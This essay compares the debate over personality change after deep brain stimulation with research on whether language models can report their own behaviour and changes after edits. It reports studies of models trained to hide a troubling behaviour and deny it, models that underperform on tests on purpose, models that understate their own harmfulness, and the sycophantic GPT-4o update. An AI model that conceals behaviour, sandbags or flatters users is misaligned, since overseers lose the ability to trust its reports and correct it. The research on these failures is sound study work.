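The 2018 article treats the 43 papers that gave no support as a sign that changes are uncommon. Whether the papers show this depends on what the researchers asked. Suppose one patient in ten changes and a team studies 20 patients. If the team asks everyone carefully and would notice every change, there is only a 12% chance that it finds none. If it is studying tremor and would notice only one change in ten, that chance rises to 82%, so finding none is almost no evidence that changes are uncommon.

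The search may have missed relevant papers. In another reply, Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera argued that the search terms were too restrictive. Neurologists often write about "hypomania", "disinhibition" or "apathy" without using words such as "identity" or "authenticity", so a search for philosophers' terms can miss the cases that would interest philosophers most. Gilbert and colleagues accept that their search had limits and say they never meant it as a systematic review. That is a reasonable defence of a rough survey, but it makes the small number of papers they found weaker evidence that personality changes are rare.

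A comparison with the number of people who have had DBS is even more misleading. The 2018 article compared the 168 patients in the eight papers with about 150,000 who had received implants worldwide, and called the number of reported changes extremely low. The resulting proportion, about 0.1%, measures how many patients researchers had studied. It would be the same if all 168 had changed beyond recognition, and it could have risen tenfold without any more patients changing if researchers had interviewed ten times as many people.

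Estimating a rate requires dividing by the number of people asked. In the 2017 interviews by Gilbert and others, 47% of patients described some feeling of estrangement from themselves. Applying that figure to all 150,000 patients would give about 70,000 people. That would be no more justified, because a small group of interviewees may not resemble patients in general. Nobody knows how often such changes happen. Pugh and colleagues criticise other parts of the argument but agree that the changes are relatively rare.

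Snoek and colleagues argued that even a small risk of such changes matters ethically. If DBS caused one patient in a hundred to gamble away the family's savings, 1,500 families would be affected among 150,000 patients. Surgeons would have good reason to mention the risk before the operation and ask about gambling afterwards, but not to describe it as a typical result.

Large trials are also poor at finding rare harms, as Bluhm and Cabrera pointed out. If a change affects 1% of patients, a trial with 124 people in its DBS group has a 29% chance of seeing no case at all. To show that DBS raises the rate from 1% to 2%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gilbert and colleagues reply that a trial's power depends on its size. That is true, but recruiting enough patients would be difficult, since EARLYSTIM needed 17 hospitals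 to recruit 251 people. Case reports cannot show how common a rare effect is, but they are better for discovering that it exists, and a careful report of switching the stimulator on and off can show what caused it in one person.

### Six ideas in one abbreviation

Snoek and colleagues also criticized the 2018 article for grouping six concepts together without defining them or specifying what would count as a change. Identity can mean being the same individual over time, or the story a person uses to make sense of their life. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, and authenticity concerns whether one's feelings and actions are really one's own. The self is the vaguest of the six and overlaps with all the others.

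A patient can change in one of these respects and not in another. Janet, the woman with OCD who had begun to speak her mind and lost friends over it, had changed in personality by most definitions, but she thought she had become more authentic. A finding that "PIAAAS changed" would be true of her but would leave out the difference between her change in personality and her sense of authenticity.

The replies include new evidence for the same point. Philip Mosley and others interviewed ten patients in Brisbane and their partners. All ten patients had developed psychiatric or behavioural symptoms after DBS, and these eased when clinicians adjusted the stimulation or repositioned a lead. Three had no psychiatric history. According to Gilbert and colleagues' summary, none of the participants thought DBS had changed the patient's identity, but some felt it had overridden the patient's autonomy.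 Some described the return of a younger, more energetic self that Parkinson's had taken away. So these interviews support the claim about autonomy in some cases, but not the claim about identity. Because the team chose patients who had had symptoms, the interviews do not show how often DBS has either effect.

Clinicians also use the words differently. Cassandra Thomson and others interviewed 16 clinicians who worked with DBS patients. Those who treated movement disorders described personality changes, often in the first three months, and said that most passed or responded to treatment. Those who treated psychiatric disorders described none, because they regarded a change in a patient as either an adverse event or a return of the patient's earlier personality.

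In their 2020 reply, Gilbert and colleagues say they never regarded PIAAAS as a single thing and used the abbreviation only for convenience. But the 2018 count sorted papers by whether they supported a change in any of its six components, so it cannot show which of the philosophers' claims lack evidence. An article about whether patients can make their recovery part of their life story needs different evidence from one about impulsiveness.

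The two sides also differ over whether questionnaires could capture these concepts. Gilbert and colleagues want instruments that can compare DBS patients with others, but admit that no score would fully reflect a patient's experience. Peter Zuk and Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz suggested a scale for autonomy that would record the direction, size and cause of a change and allow for the patient's own idea of autonomy. Snoek and colleagues were doubtful, because people mean different things by the same words. De Haan's interviews give them some support, since patients understood "changed as a person" in two ways. Alexandre Erler thought that researchers could measure much of this, but that part of it would always be a judgement about values. Researchers could use a scale to record how often Adrian talks to strangers, but not to decide whether his new openness is the real Adrian.

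### Arguing ahead of the data

The 2018 article listed Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu's paper on DBS for anorexia among those that did not accurately reflect first-hand studies. Pugh and colleagues reply that no such studies existed when they wrote it. They had instead reasoned from what scientists knew about the brain circuits involved. If anorexia is a compulsion, and stimulation strengthens a patient's control over it, there is little reason to worry about her authenticity. If it is a disorder of emotion, and stimulation dulls her distress, she may wonder whether her new feelings are her own. If stimulation makes food rewarding although she still does not want to eat, her desires may conflict with her values.

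Reasoning from mechanisms is a legitimate way to decide what to look for. Pugh and colleagues point out that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine includes it in its hierarchy of evidence, though at the lowest level for every kind of harm. They add that de Haan and colleagues' OCD interviews later reflected themes from Pugh and colleagues' work. The interviews support that work less than this suggests, because its main conclusion was that DBS would have no simple effect on authenticity, and almost any mixture of answers would have fitted that conclusion.

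Kubu and colleagues largely accept the charge of exaggeration and blame a gulf between the humanities and the sciences. They want philosophers to work in teams with patients, families and clinicians who have treated hundreds of patients. They also want researchers to enrol patients consecutively, to avoid selecting the most striking cases, and to describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

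Their example is control. In 2008 the sociologist Elsa Gisquet argued that DBS takes control away from patients in several parts of their lives. Kubu and colleagues had patients rate their control over their symptoms, their personal goals and their lives in general, and all three ratings rose after surgery. This is good evidence against a general loss of control, although a patient having a manic episode might also rate their control highly.

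The conclusion that DBS did not alter what patients value is too strong. Most patients changed the order of their goals within three months. The changes in personal goals were slight and did not correlate significantly with how far patients had achieved them. This suggests that achieving goals did not cause the reordering, but it leaves open whether something else about DBS did.

Kubu and colleagues worry that unfounded claims will put patients off a treatment that could help them. Gilbert and colleagues share this worry, and say that researchers who make such claims would bear great responsibility for the result. The concern is sensible, but it is a prediction that needs evidence. Testing it would mean asking people who turned DBS down why they did, and whether anything they had read influenced them. Gilbert and colleagues also say that ethical recommendations need to rest on certainties,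 but medicine seldom has those, and doctors routinely warn patients about side effects they only suspect.

Their 2020 conclusion is more cautious than the talk of a bubble. They suggest that neuroethicists might remain agnostic about whether DBS causes unintended changes in PIAAAS. They say the question is hard because the frequency of complex side effects is difficult to estimate, and because patients, relatives and doctors can give very different accounts of the same patient after DBS. The second reason connects the philosophers' dispute to the one between husband and wife, since the number of patients counted as changed depends on whose account is used.

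Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, still found considerable conflict over whether DBS changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self (PIAAAS), and whether such changes matter. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) called the ethical debates about psychiatric DBS, especially those about personality, largely speculative.

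Researchers have since collected some of the data that both sides wanted, notably in the Cleveland study by Merner and colleagues. That study measured change better than the earlier ones did, but it had no control group, so the cause of any change remains unresolved.

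## What a language model says about itself and how it behaves

A developer who edits a language model can keep an exact copy from before the edit for comparison, which is impossible with a DBS patient. The developer can also ask the edited model what it is like. The model's answer, in its own words or on a questionnaire, is its self-report. A behavioural test gives the model set tasks, and people, fixed rules or another model score its responses. Asking takes much less work than testing, so accurate self-reports would be very useful. In studies of ordinary chatbots, self-reports have mostly been inaccurate, but few of these studies tested whether a model can report a change in itself.

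### Where the answer comes from

A man who says he has become more patient can at least draw on memories of last week, but a chatbot usually starts each conversation with no record of the others. It answers a question about its patience as it would one about the capital of France, by predicting a likely continuation of the text. When a developer edits the model, the edit changes the numbers used to make that prediction, so it can change how the model behaves, how it describes itself, or both.

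Ordinary training changes how a language model describes itself. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers fine-tune it to act as an assistant. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 67 models before and after fine-tuning. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning rose in 62 of the 67 models, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

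Among 41 chatbots, the quarter that agreed least with statements about distress, flaws and loss of control scored 0.19 when they answered as themselves but 0.47 when they answered as a typical person. These models could easily produce such statements but seldom made them about themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues compare this to a person trying to make a good impression, except that here the people who prepared the training data are managing the impression.

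The descriptions may still be true, since the same training may also make a model behave more warmly. To find out, researchers have to compare the descriptions with the model's behaviour.

### Human questionnaires and behaviour on tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 chatbots the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control, then tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, each chatbot was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, it answered a moral dilemma and then received it again with a user's contrary opinion attached. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy.

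The models' questionnaire answers suggested a stable personality. Their Big Five answers varied 40% less in fine-tuned models than in base models, and the traits were related to self-control much as they are in people. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists have found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, and one, Qwen3 235B, reached 82%.

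This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing repeated runs under slightly different instructions and random settings. This is like giving one calm man the same questionnaire 27 times, then checking whether he gambled more on the days when he scored a point higher for extraversion. His scores could be accurate and still fail this test, because they hardly vary. A model also doesn't have to resemble humans to describe itself accurately. It might be both talkative and cautious with cards, and report both correctly.

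Another of their experiments avoids these problems. When they told the models to adopt an agreeable personality, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001), but sycophancy hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67). Agreeable people are not always sycophantic, but this is a large difference. Although an instruction is a much more superficial change than a value edit, the result shows that a developer can change what a model writes about itself without changing the related behaviour much.

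### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires designed for people may also measure the wrong things. Chatbots differ in how often they refuse reasonable requests or add unwanted disclaimers, and the Big Five Inventory covers neither. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such habits and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

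To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated them all, though none rated models from its own developer. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
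| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' answers about themselves barely correlated with the human ratings. The average correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), which rules out even a moderate relationship on average. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this. For guardedness, the ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but it was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself a little less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

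Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, about 71% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings, although with only 25 models the interval still includes zero. People's self-ratings also tend to match others' ratings best for traits that are easy to see and fairly neutral. But models that called themselves wordy did not clearly write more words (correlation 0.12). If their answers tracked anything, it was probably the unrequested additions that readers notice.

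For responsiveness, self-reports matched the model judges much better than they matched people, and the gap remained after Contreras allowed for the length and formatting of the replies. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. The judges and the tested models may agree because they have learned a similar picture of a good assistant. Their agreement would then be like that between a patient's wife and a neurologist who got her view from the wife. But the evidence for the gap is thin. The p-value was 0.04, and if Contreras had run the same test on all five traits, there would have been about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong by luck alone.

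The models' rankings also depended on the wording of the questions. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same habits, the new rankings were unrelated to the old ones (average correlation −0.07). A developer who asked models about caution in both ways could therefore get two different rankings from self-reports alone.

### When the answers do predict behaviour

Even in humans, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. People's stated intentions about a specific act predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, therefore tried more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, they tested 11 models, asking each model, for instance, how carefully it intended to turn over cards in the game it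 was about to play.

When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, self-report and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three tasks, with 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on any of the three. On a fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the correlation was negative (−0.59), meaning that a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from similar findings in people.

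In the same conversation, however, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so they may influence its later behavior. Similarly, a patient who has just told his neurologist how calm he feels may make a point of sitting still for the rest of the appointment. The questions also described a policy, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked to evaluate.

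When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the task in a separate conversation from the questionnaire, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the card game. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between conversations (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced the models' behaviour rather than measured a lasting tendency. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relationship overall.

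Self-reports of honesty matched behaviour much better, at 0.53. But the honesty task required models to state how confident they were in their answers, so the "behaviour" it measured was partly another self-report. A model that generally expresses high confidence could give matching responses on the questionnaire and the task.

For a value edit, separate conversations are the relevant case, because a model's users will not have given it a questionnaire first.

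### Self-knowledge or knowledge of chatbots

A model could also predict its own behaviour fairly well using only general information about chatbots. Most chatbots do badly in the same exam subjects, so a model trained on text about chatbots can estimate where it will do badly. Similarly, a 70-year-old man who says he is "a bit forgetful these days" may be basing this on what he believes about people his age.

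In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine sets of behavioural tests on nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They asked each model to predict how often it would show the tested behaviour in each situation, then correlated the predictions with what it did. The average correlation was 0.04. The sycophancy test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, in different school subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

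Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models could partly predict how AI assistants behave, but asking a model about itself did not improve the prediction.

This comparison could miss self-knowledge if the models all behave alike, because a general description would then be as good as an individual one. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of reliable variation specific to each model ranged from about 4% for exam performance to about 97% for tests of whether an agent follows company policy. On two of the most distinctive tests, models' predictions were slightly better when they were asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' predictions about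 themselves matched a given model's behavior about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so these tests showed no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves.

The only consistent effect of asking the model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower its predictions of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Developers should therefore give less weight to a model's assurance that it is harmless than to an admission that it is not.

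### Why a comparison between models cannot settle the matter

None of these results shows whether an edited model can report its own change. Suppose one model flatters users in 20% of conversations and rates its flattery 5 out of 10, while another flatters them in 60% and rates its flattery 3. Comparing the two models makes the ratings look misleading, because the model that flatters less gives itself the higher score. If the developer then edits both models to halve their flattery, and their ratings fall to 3 and 1, each model has correctly reported that it flatters less, even though the ratings still rank the two models in the wrong order.

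Conversely, the self-ratings of a set of models could rank them perfectly, yet each model could repeat its old rating after an edit. Vazire's comparisons between people likewise couldn't show whether self-ratings track change. To learn about change, researchers have to alter a model and then question that same model.

### Models that describe what training taught them

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming or describing it, then asked the models about that behaviour. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to prefer risky choices described itself as risk-seeking when asked about its attitude to lotteries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), another model, trained on code with security flaws, could state that the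 code it wrote was insecure.

A model guessing from how chatbots generally behave would not give such answers, since most chatbots are not risk-seeking. A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes guessing an even less likely explanation. They trained two OpenAI models to choose between options by giving randomly chosen weights to their features. A model might learn to give a flat's light three times as much weight as its size. Afterwards the models could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

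This still does not show that a model observes itself. Training on risky choices may make words about risk more likely everywhere, including in sentences that begin "I am". The behaviour and the description would then share a cause, and neither would depend on the other. A developer could still rely on the description as long as it always changed with the behaviour, but further training can separate the two. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied 56 models whose makers had trained them to show a troubling behaviour and then trained them not to admit it. The team examined two of these models closely, and neither ever admitted the behaviour under direct questioning, although both still had it.

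Models also reveal much less about their behaviour when asked open questions than when asked about a specific topic. Shenoy and colleagues took models with one trained-in behaviour and asked them open questions, such as whether they did anything unusual with certain kinds of request. Three Qwen3 models of different sizes described the behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger two did no better than the smallest. Betley and colleagues' question about lotteries was easier because it named the topic. Similarly, a neurologist who asks a patient whether he has been spending more will learn more than one who asks whether anything has changed. But a specific question can suggest its own answer, so a developer should also put it to the unedited copy.

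Training can also improve a model's predictions about itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same record of it, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed, as a developer would want after an edit. But Blandfort and Pawar later found that such training helped only with the behaviour it covered. It also altered that behaviour, so the retrained model was partly describing how it behaved before the training. Similarly, patients with frontotemporal dementia and poor insight described the personality they had before they fell ill as if it were their current one.

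### Noticing a change as it happens

Researchers have also tested whether a model can detect interference with its own processing. While a model was answering a simple question, Lindsey added a pattern of internal activity that stood for some idea, such as writing in capital letters. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model sometimes named the idea. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result and calls the overall evidence on this kind of self-access mixed.

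Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were only noticing that something was odd. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with interference was also an unusual trial, so the two explanations predicted the same answers. They therefore added trials in which the written prompt pushed the model towards an idea and nobody touched its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported interference in these trials too, even though the instructions explained the difference. (They could not test Lindsey's own models, which are not available outside Anthropic.)

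*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a similar result for the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Models detected alterations to another model's reasoning about as well as alterations to their own, so they seem to have recognised faulty reasoning in general rather than departures from their own style.

A test of introspection can also be easier than it looks. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence was affected. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, though its score fell to 37.7% when the disturbance entered at a slightly later stage of processing. But a simple statistical classifier could identify the sentence from the model's internal activity with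 98.3% accuracy much earlier in training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance (11.1%). Even in an untrained network filled with random numbers, the classifier was right 37% of the time. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it need not be able to inspect anything else about itself.

All these experiments are limited as evidence about value edits because they test brief disturbances. A disturbance that lasts for one sentence stands out against the model's normal activity, but a value edit changes the normal activity itself, so its effects do not stand out in this way. Similarly, a patient might notice at once when a clinician switches the stimulator on, and still not notice over the following year that he has become unkind.

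### Asking the same model before and after

The studies closest to the developer's situation measure both the self-report and the behaviour of one model at several stages. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the replies were and asked the models to rate themselves. These self-ratings resemble prospective ratings, because each version of a model described only its present self.

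These are the averages for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1:

| | Original model | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | about 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | about 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, far higher than the average of 0.09 that Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings. The models' descriptions of themselves changed in the right direction after both kinds of training, and for the code models they also changed by about the right amount.

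The trivia models' self-ratings overstated their recovery. The ratings had returned roughly 80% of the way to their original level, while harmfulness had returned less than halfway. This discrepancy was mainly in the two smaller sizes, since the largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have stopped the corrective training too early.

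Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but averaged the self-ratings. A model that was usually harmless but occasionally very harmful would get a high harmfulness score, even if its self-rating accurately described its typical behaviour.

The trivia models' admissions may not reflect self-knowledge either. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because "harmless" was the right answer. Retraining on correct answers would then lead it to call itself harmless again, whether or not its behaviour had recovered. This would explain why the self-ratings ran ahead of behaviour in the trivia models and not in the code models. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as bad without examining anything.

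Value edits can also have side effects, which models have been bad at reporting. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes. They measured how readily each one complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud or malware, and compared it with the model it came from. Then they asked each fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

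The answers were right 13 to 32% of the time, depending on the group of models and categories, compared with 33% for random guessing. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models consistently leaned towards the wrong answer, though some replies may not have fitted any of the three options.

The question was also harder than the one Vaugrante and colleagues asked. It called for something like a retrospective rating, but a fine-tuned model has no memory of its earlier self. Some of the changes were also tiny. Yoshida and colleagues scored each reply from 1 to 5 and counted an average shift of 0.08 as a change. In the smallest category, which had 20 prompts, a model was classed as "slightly riskier" if two replies got worse by one point each. No patient or relative would notice a change of that size. A developer would therefore do better to ask the original and the edited model the same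 questions about their present behaviour and compare the answers.

### Training a model to report its changes

Models rarely describe their own changes well unaided, so some researchers have trained them to do it. Goel and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), and Shenoy and colleagues extended it. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour. They train a single adapter, a small set of numbers added to the model, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when asked. They then attach the adapter to a model whose behaviour they did not choose.

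With an adapter, the largest of the three Qwen3 models correctly described trained-in behaviours of familiar kinds 77% of the time. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models trained to hide something. Even a very small adapter worked fairly well, which suggests that the information was already in the model but ordinary questions had failed to bring it out.

The gains were smaller on the side effects that Yoshida and colleagues studied. With the better of two adapters, models answered correctly 52 to 73% of the time, compared with 44 to 65% for a baseline of always giving the most common answer. In the hardest test for one family of models, the adapter scored 51.9% and the baseline 51.0%.

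Adapters also make models report behaviours they don't have, often ones from the adapters' own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. With the adapter, these models reported underperforming in 33% of replies, but models that did not underperform also reported it in 16% of theirs. At these rates, if 10 of 100 models underperformed and a developer took one reply from each, the adapter would flag about three models correctly and 14 wrongly. The developer could still use the results to decide which models to test first.

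## Judging whether a value edit changed a model's character

After a developer edits a model's values, reports of a change in character can come from three sources, much like those around a DBS patient. The model is like the patient because it can produce a description of itself. Regular users are like relatives. They deal with the model every day, often in long private conversations that no test covers, and they may be attached to how it used to be. The developer's evaluators are like clinicians. They have standard tests, experience of many earlier models and the power to change the settings, but they also work for the company that made the edit, just as the clinicians who assess a patient often work at the hospital that operated.

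The comparison is useful because the same misunderstandings can arise. A user who complains that a chatbot has become "colder" may be comparing it with last week's version or last year's, and may mean that it writes shorter replies or that it no longer seems to care. Strong feelings can also affect what users report. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved over a personality update. Their grief is good evidence that something they valued is missing, but they may be wrong about what it was.

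### What a developer can do that a neurologist cannot

A developer who has kept the old version can run it beside the new one, put the same question to both thousands of times, and show the replies to raters who don't know which version produced them. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the old version. A stored model also doesn't change between tests, so there is no equivalent of an advancing disease to allow for.

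Outsiders can't always compare a model directly with its earlier version. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it kept them available to programmers, according to its help pages. But if a developer withdraws a version completely, users have only their memories and saved conversations to judge by, much as relatives rely on what they remember of a patient before a brain intervention.

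An edited model normally has no memory of what it was like before the edit, whereas a patient can at least try to remember life before the intervention. In this respect the model's self-report is less reliable than the patient's, so "Have you changed?" is a poor question to ask it.

Unlike a patient, a model also runs as many copies, which hold millions of conversations at once under different instructions. Each user sees only their own conversations, so two users who give opposite descriptions of the same version may both be right.

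### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. On Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model.

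OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. OpenAI therefore intended some change of character, and the sycophancy was a side effect.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. In this kind of training, a model writes replies, several "reward signals" rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce highly rated replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

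Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that the behaviour was slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

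None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the good results did not contradict the experts.

The small trial with users had a different weakness. OpenAI measured votes, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score as well on these measures as a better one. Votes had also helped train the update, so a rise in approval would partly have confirmed that the training had worked. Users probably reported their preferences honestly, but nobody had asked them whether the model's replies were truthful.

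OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like those of its experts block a release, even when the metrics are good. That is reasonable, but the company does not disclose how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers doubt every second update, their doubts are weak evidence. A developer could learn more from such doubts by asking the testers which replies bothered them, writing a few hundred prompts similar to the ones that led to those replies, and running the old and new models on them.

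Neither account mentions asking the model about its own flattery. Asking would probably have helped little, because models' self-reports about sycophancy are poor predictors of their behaviour in other conversations. The accounts also give no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

### Users who missed GPT-4o

In early 2026, users and a developer disagreed more directly about a model's character. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. The company acknowledged that some users preferred the model's warmth, but said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Thousands protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many complained that the newer models had lost their empathy.

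The 0.1% figure measures popularity, which doesn't settle whether the model's character changed. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, so many of the other users may not have been able to choose it.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. The researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o, with a model called o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the newer generation. Another language model then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

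| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant (p = 0.115), but those in crisis detection and advice safety were. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a different change for a loss of empathy. GPT-4o often missed a crisis but reliably declined to give risky advice, whereas GPT-5-mini detected crises but sometimes said too much.

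The scores do show that the models behave differently in emotional conversations. OpenAI had also worked to change this behavior. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. So the protesters were probably right that something had changed.

It is less certain whether they were wrong about empathy. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for every model, which left little room for one to score higher than another. No person checked the scores, and the scoring tool belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. Most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2, which the study did not include. The protesters never rated the replies, so it is a guess that they were reacting to how the models handled crises and advice.

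A blinded comparison would be more informative. Researchers could show #keep4o supporters pairs of unlabelled replies to the same message, one of them from GPT-4o, and ask which they find warmer. A supporter who chose GPT-4o's reply in 65 of 100 pairs would very probably be responding to a real difference. Chance alone would produce about 50, so a supporter with that score might be attached to the model's name rather than to its replies.

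Such complaints are also common enough that one alone proves little. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were calling GPT-6.2 inferior to the model it was replacing.

### When the edit is not the cause

Users may notice a real change but misidentify its cause. In March and April 2026, many people complained that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could not at first reproduce the problem through its own use of the tool or its tests. It eventually found three causes: it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction limited the length of replies.

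None of these changed the underlying models. The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, which a user could easily have mistaken for a change in the model. This is like a family blaming deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery for changes caused by adjustments to the stimulator settings and medication.

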